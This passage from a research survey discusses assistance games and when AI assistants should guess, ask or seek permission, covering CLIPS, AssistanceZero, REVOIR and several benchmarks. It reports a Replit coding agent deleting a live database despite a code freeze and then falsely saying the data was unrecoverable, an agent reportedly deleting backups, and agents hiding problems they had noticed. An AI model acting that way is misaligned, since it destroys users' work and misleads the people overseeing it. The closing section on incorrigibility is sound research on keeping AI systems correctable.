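Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found one such structure. In the block-building game described earlier, a robot that takes the person's moves literally may build the L when the person wants the other shape. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the other shape, seeing a block at the side can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is only 0.33 when b is 0.2.

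Their method adds two steps of reasoning. The robot first models a person who predicts how such a literal-minded robot would respond and picks the block that leads to the best joint result. That person would put the block on top for the L and at the side for the other shape. The robot then assumes the real person chose in the same way, so it can tell from one block which shape they want. The person needs no extra move to signal this, because each block is also a correct step towards the shape it indicates.

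When every goal has a signal of this kind, the robot is uncertain for only one move and the game becomes easy to solve. But each goal needs at least one action that signals only that goal, so there can't be more goals than actions. The only worked example has two goals and assumes idealised, almost perfectly rational people.

An earlier system, CLIPS, can interpret instructions in ordinary language. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) tested it on puzzles in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems. CLIPS sees the person make some moves and say something like "Can you pass me the red key?" For each gem, it works out a joint plan for reaching it and calculates how likely the person's moves would be under that plan. A language model then scores how likely the instruction would be as a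 summary of the plan. CLIPS combines the two likelihoods using Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each gem is to be the goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

Over 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. It gave 0.55 when it used only the instruction and 0.31 when it used only the moves. In two puzzles, CLIPS found solutions that a literal reading of the instruction would have missed. In one, the person asked for a single red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. In the other, "the red door" could have meant either of two doors, and CLIPS unlocked the one that led to both of the gems the person might have wanted.

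The calculation has to treat the assistant's own actions differently from the person's. If the assistant had stood still so far and counted its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, it might conclude that the person had chosen a goal that required no help.

CLIPS has to list every possible goal in advance, which was feasible for four gems or the 6 to 12 household tasks in a second test. It also can't ask questions. Its planning rule assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information.

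### A building game with more than 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with goals as varied as those of real users, but one that a university laboratory could simulate quickly. They chose house-building in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The space is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The human sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. More than 10^400 blueprints are possible.

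Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward equal to how much each action reduces the number of steps needed to finish the house, so a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Some help, such as digging out a foundation once the human has outlined it, requires little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a great deal.

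#### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do almost nothing

The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a simulated human as its partner. PPO could easily learn to build a house when given the blueprint. Without it, the standard version built none of the house, and the simulated human needed about as many actions as it did alone. After the researchers made several changes to the network and the reward, the best version built 7 per cent of the house.

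The likely reason is that PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward that depended partly on what the human did. Even a sensible guess would sometimes lose a point, and early in training most guesses were wrong, so the clearest lesson for the assistant was to leave the blocks alone. If a block is right three times in ten, placing it yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while doing nothing yields 0.

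One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks instead. The shared reward removes that incentive, but it is also part of why learning was so hard.

#### Predicting first, then planning

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules for winning and the effect of each move. In an assistance game, the assistant can't compute either in advance, because the reward depends on the human's hidden goal and the next state depends on what the human does. AssistanceZero's network therefore predicts the goal and the human's next action, as well as suggesting promising actions for the assistant and estimating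 the reward still to come.

The goal output gives a probability for each block type in each cell, about 11,000 numbers for the whole grid, rather than a list of houses. This lets the method handle 10^400 goals. Each time the human acts, the network makes new predictions from the whole history.

Before each move, the assistant runs many imagined continuations:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that have scored well so far or that it has seldom tried.
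2. It draws a human response from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state of the grid and estimates the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not explored, asks the network how much reward is still to come from there, and uses the total to update its estimate for every action along the way.

If h′ is the history including the imagined moves, the estimated reward in the third step is

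R̂ = Σ R(s, aH, aR; θ) × p(θ | h′)

where the sum runs over possible goals. For example, if the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a cell should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At a probability of 0.4 it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere or wait for more evidence. This is the theory's prescription in miniature, with the assistant acting where it is confident and holding back where it is not.

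During training, the program has access to the blueprint and can use it to correct the network's predictions. The network also learns to choose the actions that the search selected. Working with the same simulated partner as PPO, the trained assistant built 27 per cent of the house. It did equally well with the search turned off after training, so extra computation during play does not explain its advantage over PPO.

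#### Which model of people?

To address the second obstacle, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. The table shows three of the simulated humans. Prediction error measures how badly each one predicted what real people did when building alone.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes |
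|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximiser was far too efficient to resemble a person. The imitator predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated until it fell far behind real builders. A combination of imitation and planning came close to people on both measures. It also produced the best assistants and the reward-maximisers the worst, judged by how well the assistants worked with all eight simulated humans. Much theoretical work assumes that people are rational apart from random error, and in this game that assumption led to poor assistants.

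#### Results

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built to resemble the early stages of language-model training. One learned to predict human builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games. The other began with the first one's training, then learned to imitate the experienced player. All three worked with the simulated human that imitates and plans ahead.

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
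|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts human builders | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of help, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

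The comparison with imitation is uneven, because the imitation-trained assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as computing power allowed. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline. They argue that raters could hardly judge single actions in this game, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just movement. The study shows that a large assistance game can be solved well enough to help people, but not that the result is better than RLHF.

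AssistanceZero also never asks a question in words, because it has no way to speak in the game. It learns only from what the human builds and breaks. That suits a task where a mistake loses one point and takes one action to undo, since in theory few questions would be worth asking there anyway. AssistanceZero is weaker evidence about tasks where mistakes are permanent.

### From blocks to language models

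Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach could train a language model, but did not try it. Messages would be the actions, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply the hidden goals. One language model would play the human, and another would read the task description and judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. Because the reward would come at the end of the conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask about anything it could not infer. It would also gain nothing by merely convincing the human that it had succeeded.

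Methods that train models to ask better questions already use much of this recipe, including a simulated user with a hidden intent and a reward for the final result. They generally lack AssistanceZero's separate predictions of the goal and of the user's next action, which allowed it to succeed where PPO had failed. A language model may need these predictions less, since it has already learned a good deal about what people tend to want.

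The quality of the simulated human also matters. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained versions of a small assistant with different user simulators, using reinforcement learning over whole conversations. On a separate set of tasks, the versions that practised with the paper's specially trained simulators met the largest share of requirements on average. Every version improved on the original assistant, even those trained with cruder simulators.

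*GTAlign* (2025) changes the game by including a payoff for the model as well as the user. The model estimates what each would gain from a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with one follow-up question, and chooses the option with the highest total. In an assistance game the assistant has no gains of its own, so it would never skip a useful question just to save itself effort.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase the user's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. Empowerment here means the user's ability to bring about the changes they want. Such an assistant should do the routine work and leave important decisions to the user, whatever their goal. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger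 share of them. The assistant doesn't have to consider the vast space of possible goals, but a user who wants one particular result may still need an assistant that finds out what it is.

### Beliefs written in words

An assistant can also apply the theory without any training by having an existing language model write out what the user might want. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game so that the set of goals can change during a conversation. A user might start with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must contain no dairy. The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose goals as the conversation proceeds, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs.

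A small test shows that the difficulty lies in generating a list of candidate goals that includes the right one. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the system 20 candidate goals that included the right one. The pairwise comparisons found it every time, while asking a model to choose or to assign probabilities succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the simpler methods.

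#### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, adds an explicit calculation of whether to ask. (The name stands for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning.) At each turn of a conversation, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about the user's intent, typically five, and can keep or drop earlier ones.
2. The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each hypothesis fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, become the weights w.
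3. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve each hypothesis. The weighted average is the immediate value of acting.
4. The model writes five possible questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it imagines the user's reply, updates the weights and estimates the value of the answer it could then give. It subtracts the burden of the question and the reply.
5. If the user can correct a poor answer, the model also imagines those corrections and adds their expected value to the value of acting.

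REVOIR asks its best question if asking has a higher value than acting, and otherwise acts. It relies on stated scores because token probabilities also vary with irrelevant features, such as typos and text length.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of "the old reports". The assistant gives a weight of 0.7 to last year's reports and 0.3 to superseded ones. The right summary is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and reading and answering a question costs the user 0.1. If the assistant has only one chance, acting is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9, so it should ask. If the user can reply with a correction that also costs 0.1, REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight. Acting is then worth

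0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

and the assistant should go ahead with last year's reports.

#### Ambiguous questions

The first test used factual questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final, while in the other the user could correct it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The word limits are the lengths beyond which a message starts to count as a burden.

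| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Questions plus corrections when the user can correct | Score in each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight word limits | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.54, 0.56 |
| REVOIR, loose word limits | 5.6 | 3.9 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Information gain, tight word limits | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Information gain, loose word limits | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.54, 0.56 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.52, 0.54 |
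| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.54, 0.57 |

With this model, only REVOIR made fewer clarifications in total when the user could correct it. It did so at six of the seven word limits tested, and the total rose slightly at the tightest. The other methods kept asking as if corrections were impossible. REVOIR's main advantage with this model was that it bothered the user less, since the methods' scores barely differed. They had little room to differ, because answering at once without any questions scored 0.49 and a model that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62.

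With GPT-5.4-mini and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR also gave better answers than ordinary reasoning when the first answer was final. Choosing questions by information gain did almost as well, but on GPT-5.4-mini it needed at least 1.3 times as many questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each message. It asked for very little clarification above the low setting, and its answers did not improve consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer and do not check whether they have understood the question. That would fit the earlier finding that reasoning models abstain less often than the models they were built from.

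Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it expected corrections, under nearly every method, so explicit calculation isn't necessary for that behaviour. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly after some reasoning beat every interactive method, including REVOIR. Its answers were long and covered several readings of the question. For the Santa question, it listed five actors from five productions. The scoring did not penalise length, so it rewarded this hedging without counting the effort of reading it.

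#### Making breakfast

In the second test, a benchmark called ADAPT, the assistant prepared breakfast in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. The table covers users who were not in the training data for the fine-tuned methods.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 29% | 0 |
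| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 43% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 51% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences in advance | 66% | 0 |

For users who appeared in the training data, REVOIR with examples reached 59 per cent and the fine-tuned policy 44 per cent, again with about a fifth of the questions. The 56 per cent is the fairer figure for REVOIR, because for users in the training data its examples included the profile of the person it was serving.

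Calculating value helped only when the assistant's beliefs about the user's preferences were good. The versions in the table keep a separate probability for each possible preference. Without examples, versions that instead weighed complete sets of preferences against one another satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of the preferences, no better than ordinary reasoning. AssistanceZero also splits the goal into parts, by predicting each cell, and in both cases this seems to make a vast space of goals manageable. Splitting should work less well when the parts depend on one another, for example when a user wants either tea with milk or coffee without it.

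#### What REVOIR leaves out

Because REVOIR looks only one step ahead, it can miss a question whose benefit depends on a second one. In the kitchen task, asking carried almost no penalty, yet REVOIR stopped after about two questions. That may have been the right place to stop, or looking only one step ahead may have made it stop too early. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, whereas a person would often ask on reaching the fridge.

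Simulating so many replies takes computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens for each question it had to answer, compared with 2,600 for ordinary reasoning. Developers may accept this when a mistake would be serious, but the extra computation would be hard to justify for every message in a chat.

All the users in these tests were simulated. The results held up when the simulated user declined to answer one clarifying question in five, with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR had not been set up to expect. A more serious doubt is whether real users would correct the assistant as often as the simulated ones did. In a small check, human readers saw 18 conversations in which the simulated user had rejected the assistant's last answer, and they said 10 of those answers would have satisfied them. Several of the 10 looked fine but conflicted with what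 the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that expects to be corrected will act sooner, and a real user may not notice that it has answered the wrong question.

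## When is it better to guess, hedge, ask or wait for permission?

How an assistant should respond to an unclear request depends on how likely its best guess is to be right, how much harm a wrong guess would do, whether that harm is reversible, and how much trouble a question would cause the user. In theory, the assistant should ask when the expected harm from guessing exceeds the trouble of answering a question. Real assistants seldom have exact figures, but a rough comparison is often enough.

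The request about old reports could come in three versions. In the first, the user wants only a draft list of reports to delete. In the second, the agent moves the reports to a recycle bin, and in the third, it deletes them permanently. In all three, there is a 70 per cent chance that "old" means last year's.

| | Draft list | Recycle bin | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong guess | The user reads the wrong list | Someone can't find a report they need | The report is gone |
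| Can anyone undo it? | There is nothing to undo | Yes, until the bin empties | Only from a backup |
| Trouble of a question | About the same as reading the list | Small, but so is the usual harm | Tiny compared with the harm |
| Best response | Guess, or list both kinds under separate headings | Move last year's reports, and say how to restore them | Ask which reports, then show the files and wait for approval |

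The recycle bin is the hardest to judge, because a mistake is reversible only if someone notices it in time. With the values used earlier, a wrong guess loses 2 if the user corrects it and 30 if the files are lost for good. If u is the chance that nobody notices before the bin empties, the expected loss from guessing is

0.3 × [2(1 − u) + 30u] = 0.6 + 8.4u

If the burden of a question is set at 1, asking becomes worthwhile once u exceeds about 5 per cent. An agent can probably move files without asking if it immediately tells the user which ones it moved, but it should probably ask first if it works overnight and records the move in a log that nobody reads.

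Clarifying questions and requests for approval guard against different mistakes. If the agent misread a date and put this year's audit on its list, asking the user what "old" means would not reveal the error, but showing them the list might. However, checking a list takes more effort than answering a question, and it only helps if the user recognises the files. A short list can catch both kinds of mistake, since a user who meant superseded reports will see that the agent picked the wrong ones.

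### What missed and needless questions cost

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark that scores missed and needless questions on the same scale. Each test begins with an ambiguous question and a set of possible intents. A simulated user holds one of them, drawn at random with equal probability. The assistant can ask questions in its own words for up to five turns. A program matches each question to one of the details that distinguish the intents, or marks it as unsupported. The score for a conversation is

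R = U − C − P

where U is 1 if the assistant ends up with the right intent and 0 if it doesn't, C is a charge for every token the assistant generates, and P is the sum of various penalties. The penalties cover unsupported questions, questions asked after the intent is already clear, and failure to answer before the turns run out. An assistant that guesses too soon tends to lose U, while one that asks too much loses through C and P.

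Regret is the score of a reference planner minus the score of the model. The planner works directly with the list of intents and the details that separate them. The researchers normalise regret by dividing it by the difference between the planner's score and that of the best immediate guess, so 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than guessing at once. The table shows five of the models tested on factual questions.

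| Model | Right intent | Questioning turns | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| K2 Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right intent about as often as GPT-4.1, but it needed nearly twice as many turns and did little better than guessing immediately. K2 Think V2 had a very poor score, but the penalty for tokens accounts for 4.58 points of its loss. That penalty counts the tokens the assistant generates, presumably including its private reasoning, so it is a poor measure of how much the user was bothered.

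In a product-search version with 377 requests, three models had normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01. None did noticeably better than the best immediate guess, even though they could have asked the shopper questions. Unreliable answers also made questions less useful. When the simulated user sometimes contradicted itself, Qwen 3.5 Flash took more than twice as many turns on the factual questions, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

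The benchmark covers only two of the four factors, how likely the best guess is and how much of a burden a question is. It penalises every wrong answer equally, and no mistake is irreversible. Ta and colleagues also made all readings equally likely and left out requests with one clearly dominant reading. Both choices favour asking, so the results probably overstate how often a question is worthwhile in ordinary conversation.

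There is little evidence on how real people react to clarifying questions. The writing and picture studies with real participants didn't measure how much the interruptions bothered them, and Anthropic's figures on how often Claude Code stops to ask don't show whether users welcomed the questions. For now, the burden of a question is mostly a value that researchers assume or a developer sets, as in the model that Berant and colleagues trained to respond to a stated penalty for asking.

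### Giving several answers at once

An assistant can answer each reading of an ambiguous request separately, instead of asking a question or silently guessing. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this. In one example, the request to a film database is for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The model should return two queries, one that applies the budget to both genres and one that applies it only to thrillers, and explain the difference.

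The researchers used reinforcement learning with two rewards. Let A be the set of correct answers, P the set of answers the model gives, and S the total similarity between the two sets when a program pairs them off as well as possible. Then

- for an ambiguous request, reward = S / |A| (recall)
- for a clear request, reward = S / |P| (precision)

Suppose a request has two correct answers and the model gives three, including both correct ones. The reward is 2/2 = 1, so the extra answer doesn't lower it. If the request is clear and only one of the three answers is correct, the reward is 1/3. The model isn't told which reward applies, so it has to learn to recognise ambiguity. The training data need only list the correct answers, without clarifying questions or written interpretations. Researchers can often collect these answers from annotators who disagreed.

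The table compares the trained model with the same model given only instructions, and with a version fine-tuned to imitate examples. "All readings" is the share of ambiguous requests for which the model gave every correct answer. "Precision" is the share of its answers to clear requests that were correct.

| | Instructions only | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage: all readings | 46% | 20% | 61% |
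| Questions about a passage: precision | 41% | 71% | 41% |
| Database requests: all readings | 4% | 59% | 74% |
| Database requests: precision | 19% | 75% | 75% |

On a second set of database requests, which neither version had seen, the version trained by reinforcement learning covered all readings of a request 49 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained by imitation. Human annotators checked 60 ambiguous requests and judged that the model's stated interpretations matched its answers at least 90 per cent of the time.

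The model's weak point is its 41 per cent precision on questions about a passage. It included the right answer to 91 per cent of the clear questions, but often added answers to readings nobody would have meant. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one. That holds when the user will read the list carefully, but spurious options take time to read and might lead a hurried user to pick the wrong one.

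They also report that their model's answers were 83 per cent similar to the correct ones, compared with 75 per cent for ACT, a system that asks clarifying questions. The two systems use different underlying models, so this is weak evidence that a list is better than a question.

Lists become unwieldy as the number of possible interpretations grows. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five interpretations per request and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more. Three independent uncertainties with two possibilities each produce eight combinations, but three short questions would resolve them.

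Listing options also works better for answers than for actions. An agent can list last year's reports and superseded ones separately and let the user choose, but it can't offer that choice after permanently deleting both sets. It can only prepare both deletions and wait, which makes the hedge a request for permission.

### When the plan itself is mistaken

Sometimes a request is clear but the plan behind it is wrong. Programmers call this the XY problem: someone wants Y, decides X is the way to get it, and asks only about X. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such requests. In one, a user asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off their cupcakes. The cupcakes are still warm, so thicker frosting may slide off too.

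An assistant that asks what kind of frosting it is will learn more about a plan that won't work. It would do better to ask whether the cupcakes have cooled, or to explain the likely mistake right away. Asking why the user wanted to delete the reports earlier seemed to have no value, but that assumed deleting them would serve the user's purpose. If the user wants to free up space and a few videos take up nearly all of it, asking about the purpose is more useful than any question about the word "old".

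Yerukola and colleagues tested single replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not measure whether the models asked good questions. The table covers 102 everyday requests that the researchers collected by hand.

| Share of replies that | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Address the stated request | 82–86% | 46% |
| Offer a solution to the underlying problem | 48–63% | 95% |
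| Focus mainly on the underlying problem | 29–36% | 82% |

The comparison favours people, because the researchers chose exchanges where the mistake was evident, often because somebody had already pointed it out. When the models had to choose between two prepared replies to these requests, they picked the one that addressed the underlying problem 64 to 79 per cent of the time. Telling them the user's real goal improved their replies, but most still fell short of the human ones. Like the models that could recognise ambiguity but didn't ask about it, these models seem better able to identify what would help than their usual replies suggest.

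People don't always welcome a correction. In the forum threads that supplied the technical requests, the person who asked the question replied only 32 per cent of the time. Yerukola and colleagues read 50 of these replies. In 21, the person accepted the new view of the problem, and in 13 they resisted or negotiated. The other 16 replies were about something else.

Mistaken plans are more serious when an agent can carry them out. *Drift-Bench*, a test of agents, rightly treats faulty premises and unclear intentions as separate types of fault, because clarifying what the user wants does not correct a false premise. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing benchmarks, for instance by naming the wrong file as the source of a bug. Agents did not have to follow the suggestion, so the original solution remained correct. Scores fell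 in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 67 to 36 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks.

In simulated customer service, agents identified the problem in their private reasoning in an average of 92 per cent of conversations. But in 23 to 34 per cent of those conversations, depending on which of three Gemini models was used, the agent never told the user. The agents needed to state their disagreement and had little need to ask a clarifying question. A general warning about misleading suggestions made them more likely to disagree openly.

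### When the purpose might be harmful

A request can also leave it unclear whether the user means harm. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models treat 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose. For example, one user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media is taking a marketing course. In the benchmark, CarryOnBench, a simulated user follows up in set ways, such as explaining the purpose, rewording the request, objecting to a refusal or saying "I see".

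For each request, the researchers listed about 18 harmless pieces of information that would serve the real purpose. One language model checked which of these each reply supplied, and another rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the 14 models.

| Situation | Useful information supplied |
|---|---|
| First reply, purpose unknown | 11–38% |
| Single reply, purpose stated at the start | 25–72% |
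| Conversation in which the user never explains the purpose | 15–50% |
| Conversation in which the user explains the purpose | 37–75% |

The first two rows show that the models could supply much of the information but left it out when they weren't told the purpose. Comparing the last row with the second overstates the difference, because the last row counts information from every reply in a conversation, and several replies can cover more than one. The third row partly controls for this, and explaining the purpose still made a large difference. Replies to messages that explained the purpose supplied 16 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average, while replies to objections or reworded requests supplied 7 points less.

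When the user explained the purpose, some models became much more likely to give harmful replies as the conversation went on. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9 per cent after the first reply to 65 per cent by the end, while for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose only from 8 to 12 per cent. Conversations that began with a refusal ended with about the same harm scores as those that began with help.

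In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the simulated user volunteers the purpose of the request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models ask about it. Asking would often be better than refusing, but the answer is weaker evidence than an answer about the word "old", because someone who wants to impersonate a celebrity to commit fraud can also claim to be taking a marketing course. All the simulated users were designed to be innocent, so the results don't show how often such a lie would work.

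A question about purpose is therefore most useful when the answer changes the kind of help needed. For the marketing student, the assistant can explain how brands imitate a celebrity's tone and how platforms treat parody accounts, which serves the stated purpose but is of little use to a fraudster. Asking for a reason offers little protection if honest and dishonest users would need the same dangerous instructions.

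### Permission before steps that are hard to undo

Developers' written rules for their models recommend something close to the four-way comparison. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, says agents are expected to "fill in details autonomously" while taking care over side effects in the world. An agent can follow both passages if it guesses at details that are easy to change and asks about the rest.

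OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October that gave clearer guidance on human intent, oversight and side effects.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution*, leaves more to the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and warn that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". They also say that firm rules make most sense where errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. Permanent deletion seems to be such a case. A rule that an agent must always get approval first will sometimes waste a user's time, but the user can rely on it without trusting the agent's estimate of its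 own confidence.

A written rule protects the user only if the agent follows it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, even though he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

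A clarifying question about intent would have added very little here, because Lemkin had already said what he wanted. The agent needed to stop and ask for permission before running the command. That would probably have saved the database if the agent had said plainly that the command would erase live data. If it had only asked whether to "update the database", Lemkin might have approved and lost the data anyway. The agent's false statement about recovery also shows why users need a way to check what an agent says about the consequences of an action.

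More training in when to ask might make such failures rarer, but an agent that ignores an explicit instruction to wait can also fail to follow a learned habit of asking. Software outside the model can enforce the wait by refusing to run a destructive command until the user approves it. Replit responded to the incident by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development would affect only a copy. Backups that the agent cannot delete offer similar protection, and would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent reportedly deleted the backups.

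## Is a model that asks questions uncertain about its objective?

An assistant that asks which reports count as "old" is unsure what one request means. It may still be certain that it knows the user's broader values and that its developers trained it to pursue the right objective. Russell's proposal concerns all three kinds of uncertainty, because he objects to machines that treat any objective people give them as certainly correct.

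### Three things to be unsure of

| The assistant may be unsure | In the deletion example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What this request means | Does "old" mean last year's or superseded? | One reply from the user |
| What the user values more widely | Would the user give up a complete record to have a tidier folder? | Many choices, requests and corrections over time |
| Whether its training reward is right | Should tidiness have earned it more than caution did? | Evidence that the score itself is wrong |

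Russell describes a person's objectives as preferences over complete futures. People's behaviour is evidence about these preferences, but it is easy to misread. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. People's preferences also change with experience, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould them into preferences that are easier to satisfy.

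Experiments on clarifying questions mostly test uncertainty about the request. Researchers hide a detail and score the assistant on whether it recovers it. A few experiments go somewhat further, such as the breakfast task with hidden preferences and the tests of whether models notice the purpose behind a mistaken plan. But none of the experiments described so far tests uncertainty about the reward, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as success and nothing the simulated user says can change the scoring.

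### Is asking only a habit?

A sceptic can argue as follows:

1. Developers train the assistant with a fixed reward, which the user cannot change.
2. The assistant asks questions because asking earned that reward.
3. If an assistant does something only because a fixed reward paid for it, the behaviour is no evidence that the assistant treats its objective as open to revision.
4. Its questions are therefore evidence of a learned habit, not of openness about the objective.

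Premises 1 and 2 are roughly true of models that researchers have trained to ask. In *ProactiveBench*, for example, raising the reward for asking was enough to make a small model ask constantly. The premises fit REVOIR less well, since it uses an explicit calculation to determine whether to ask and needs no training to do so.

Premise 3 is the weak one. An agent in an assistance game also maximises one fixed quantity, the expected reward over the possible goals:

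best action = the a that maximises Σ b(θ) R(a; θ)

This rule never changes, but the user's words and actions change the belief b, and the best action changes with it. If a fixed reward ruled out uncertainty about the objective, no agent in an assistance game could be uncertain, including the agents Russell recommends. The important question is whether evidence from the user improves what the assistant does.

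The reply refutes premise 3, but it shows only that a trained assistant could be acting on uncertainty. Two assistants could ask the same questions in every training conversation, one because it is considering two readings of the request and the other because it has learned that asking a question after the word "old" tends to be rewarded. We could tell them apart only by observing them in new situations.

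The reply also has a limit. Evidence from the user can change which of the goals allowed by the designers the agent thinks is likely, but it doesn't change the reward function R or the starting belief. Even an ideal agent can therefore be quite unsure what the user is requesting while treating the formula it uses to interpret the answer as fixed.

### When the reward formula is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that formula contains an error. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. The human recommends an action before the system chooses. With the right formula, the system treats a recommendation of the safe action as evidence that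 θ is 1, and complies.

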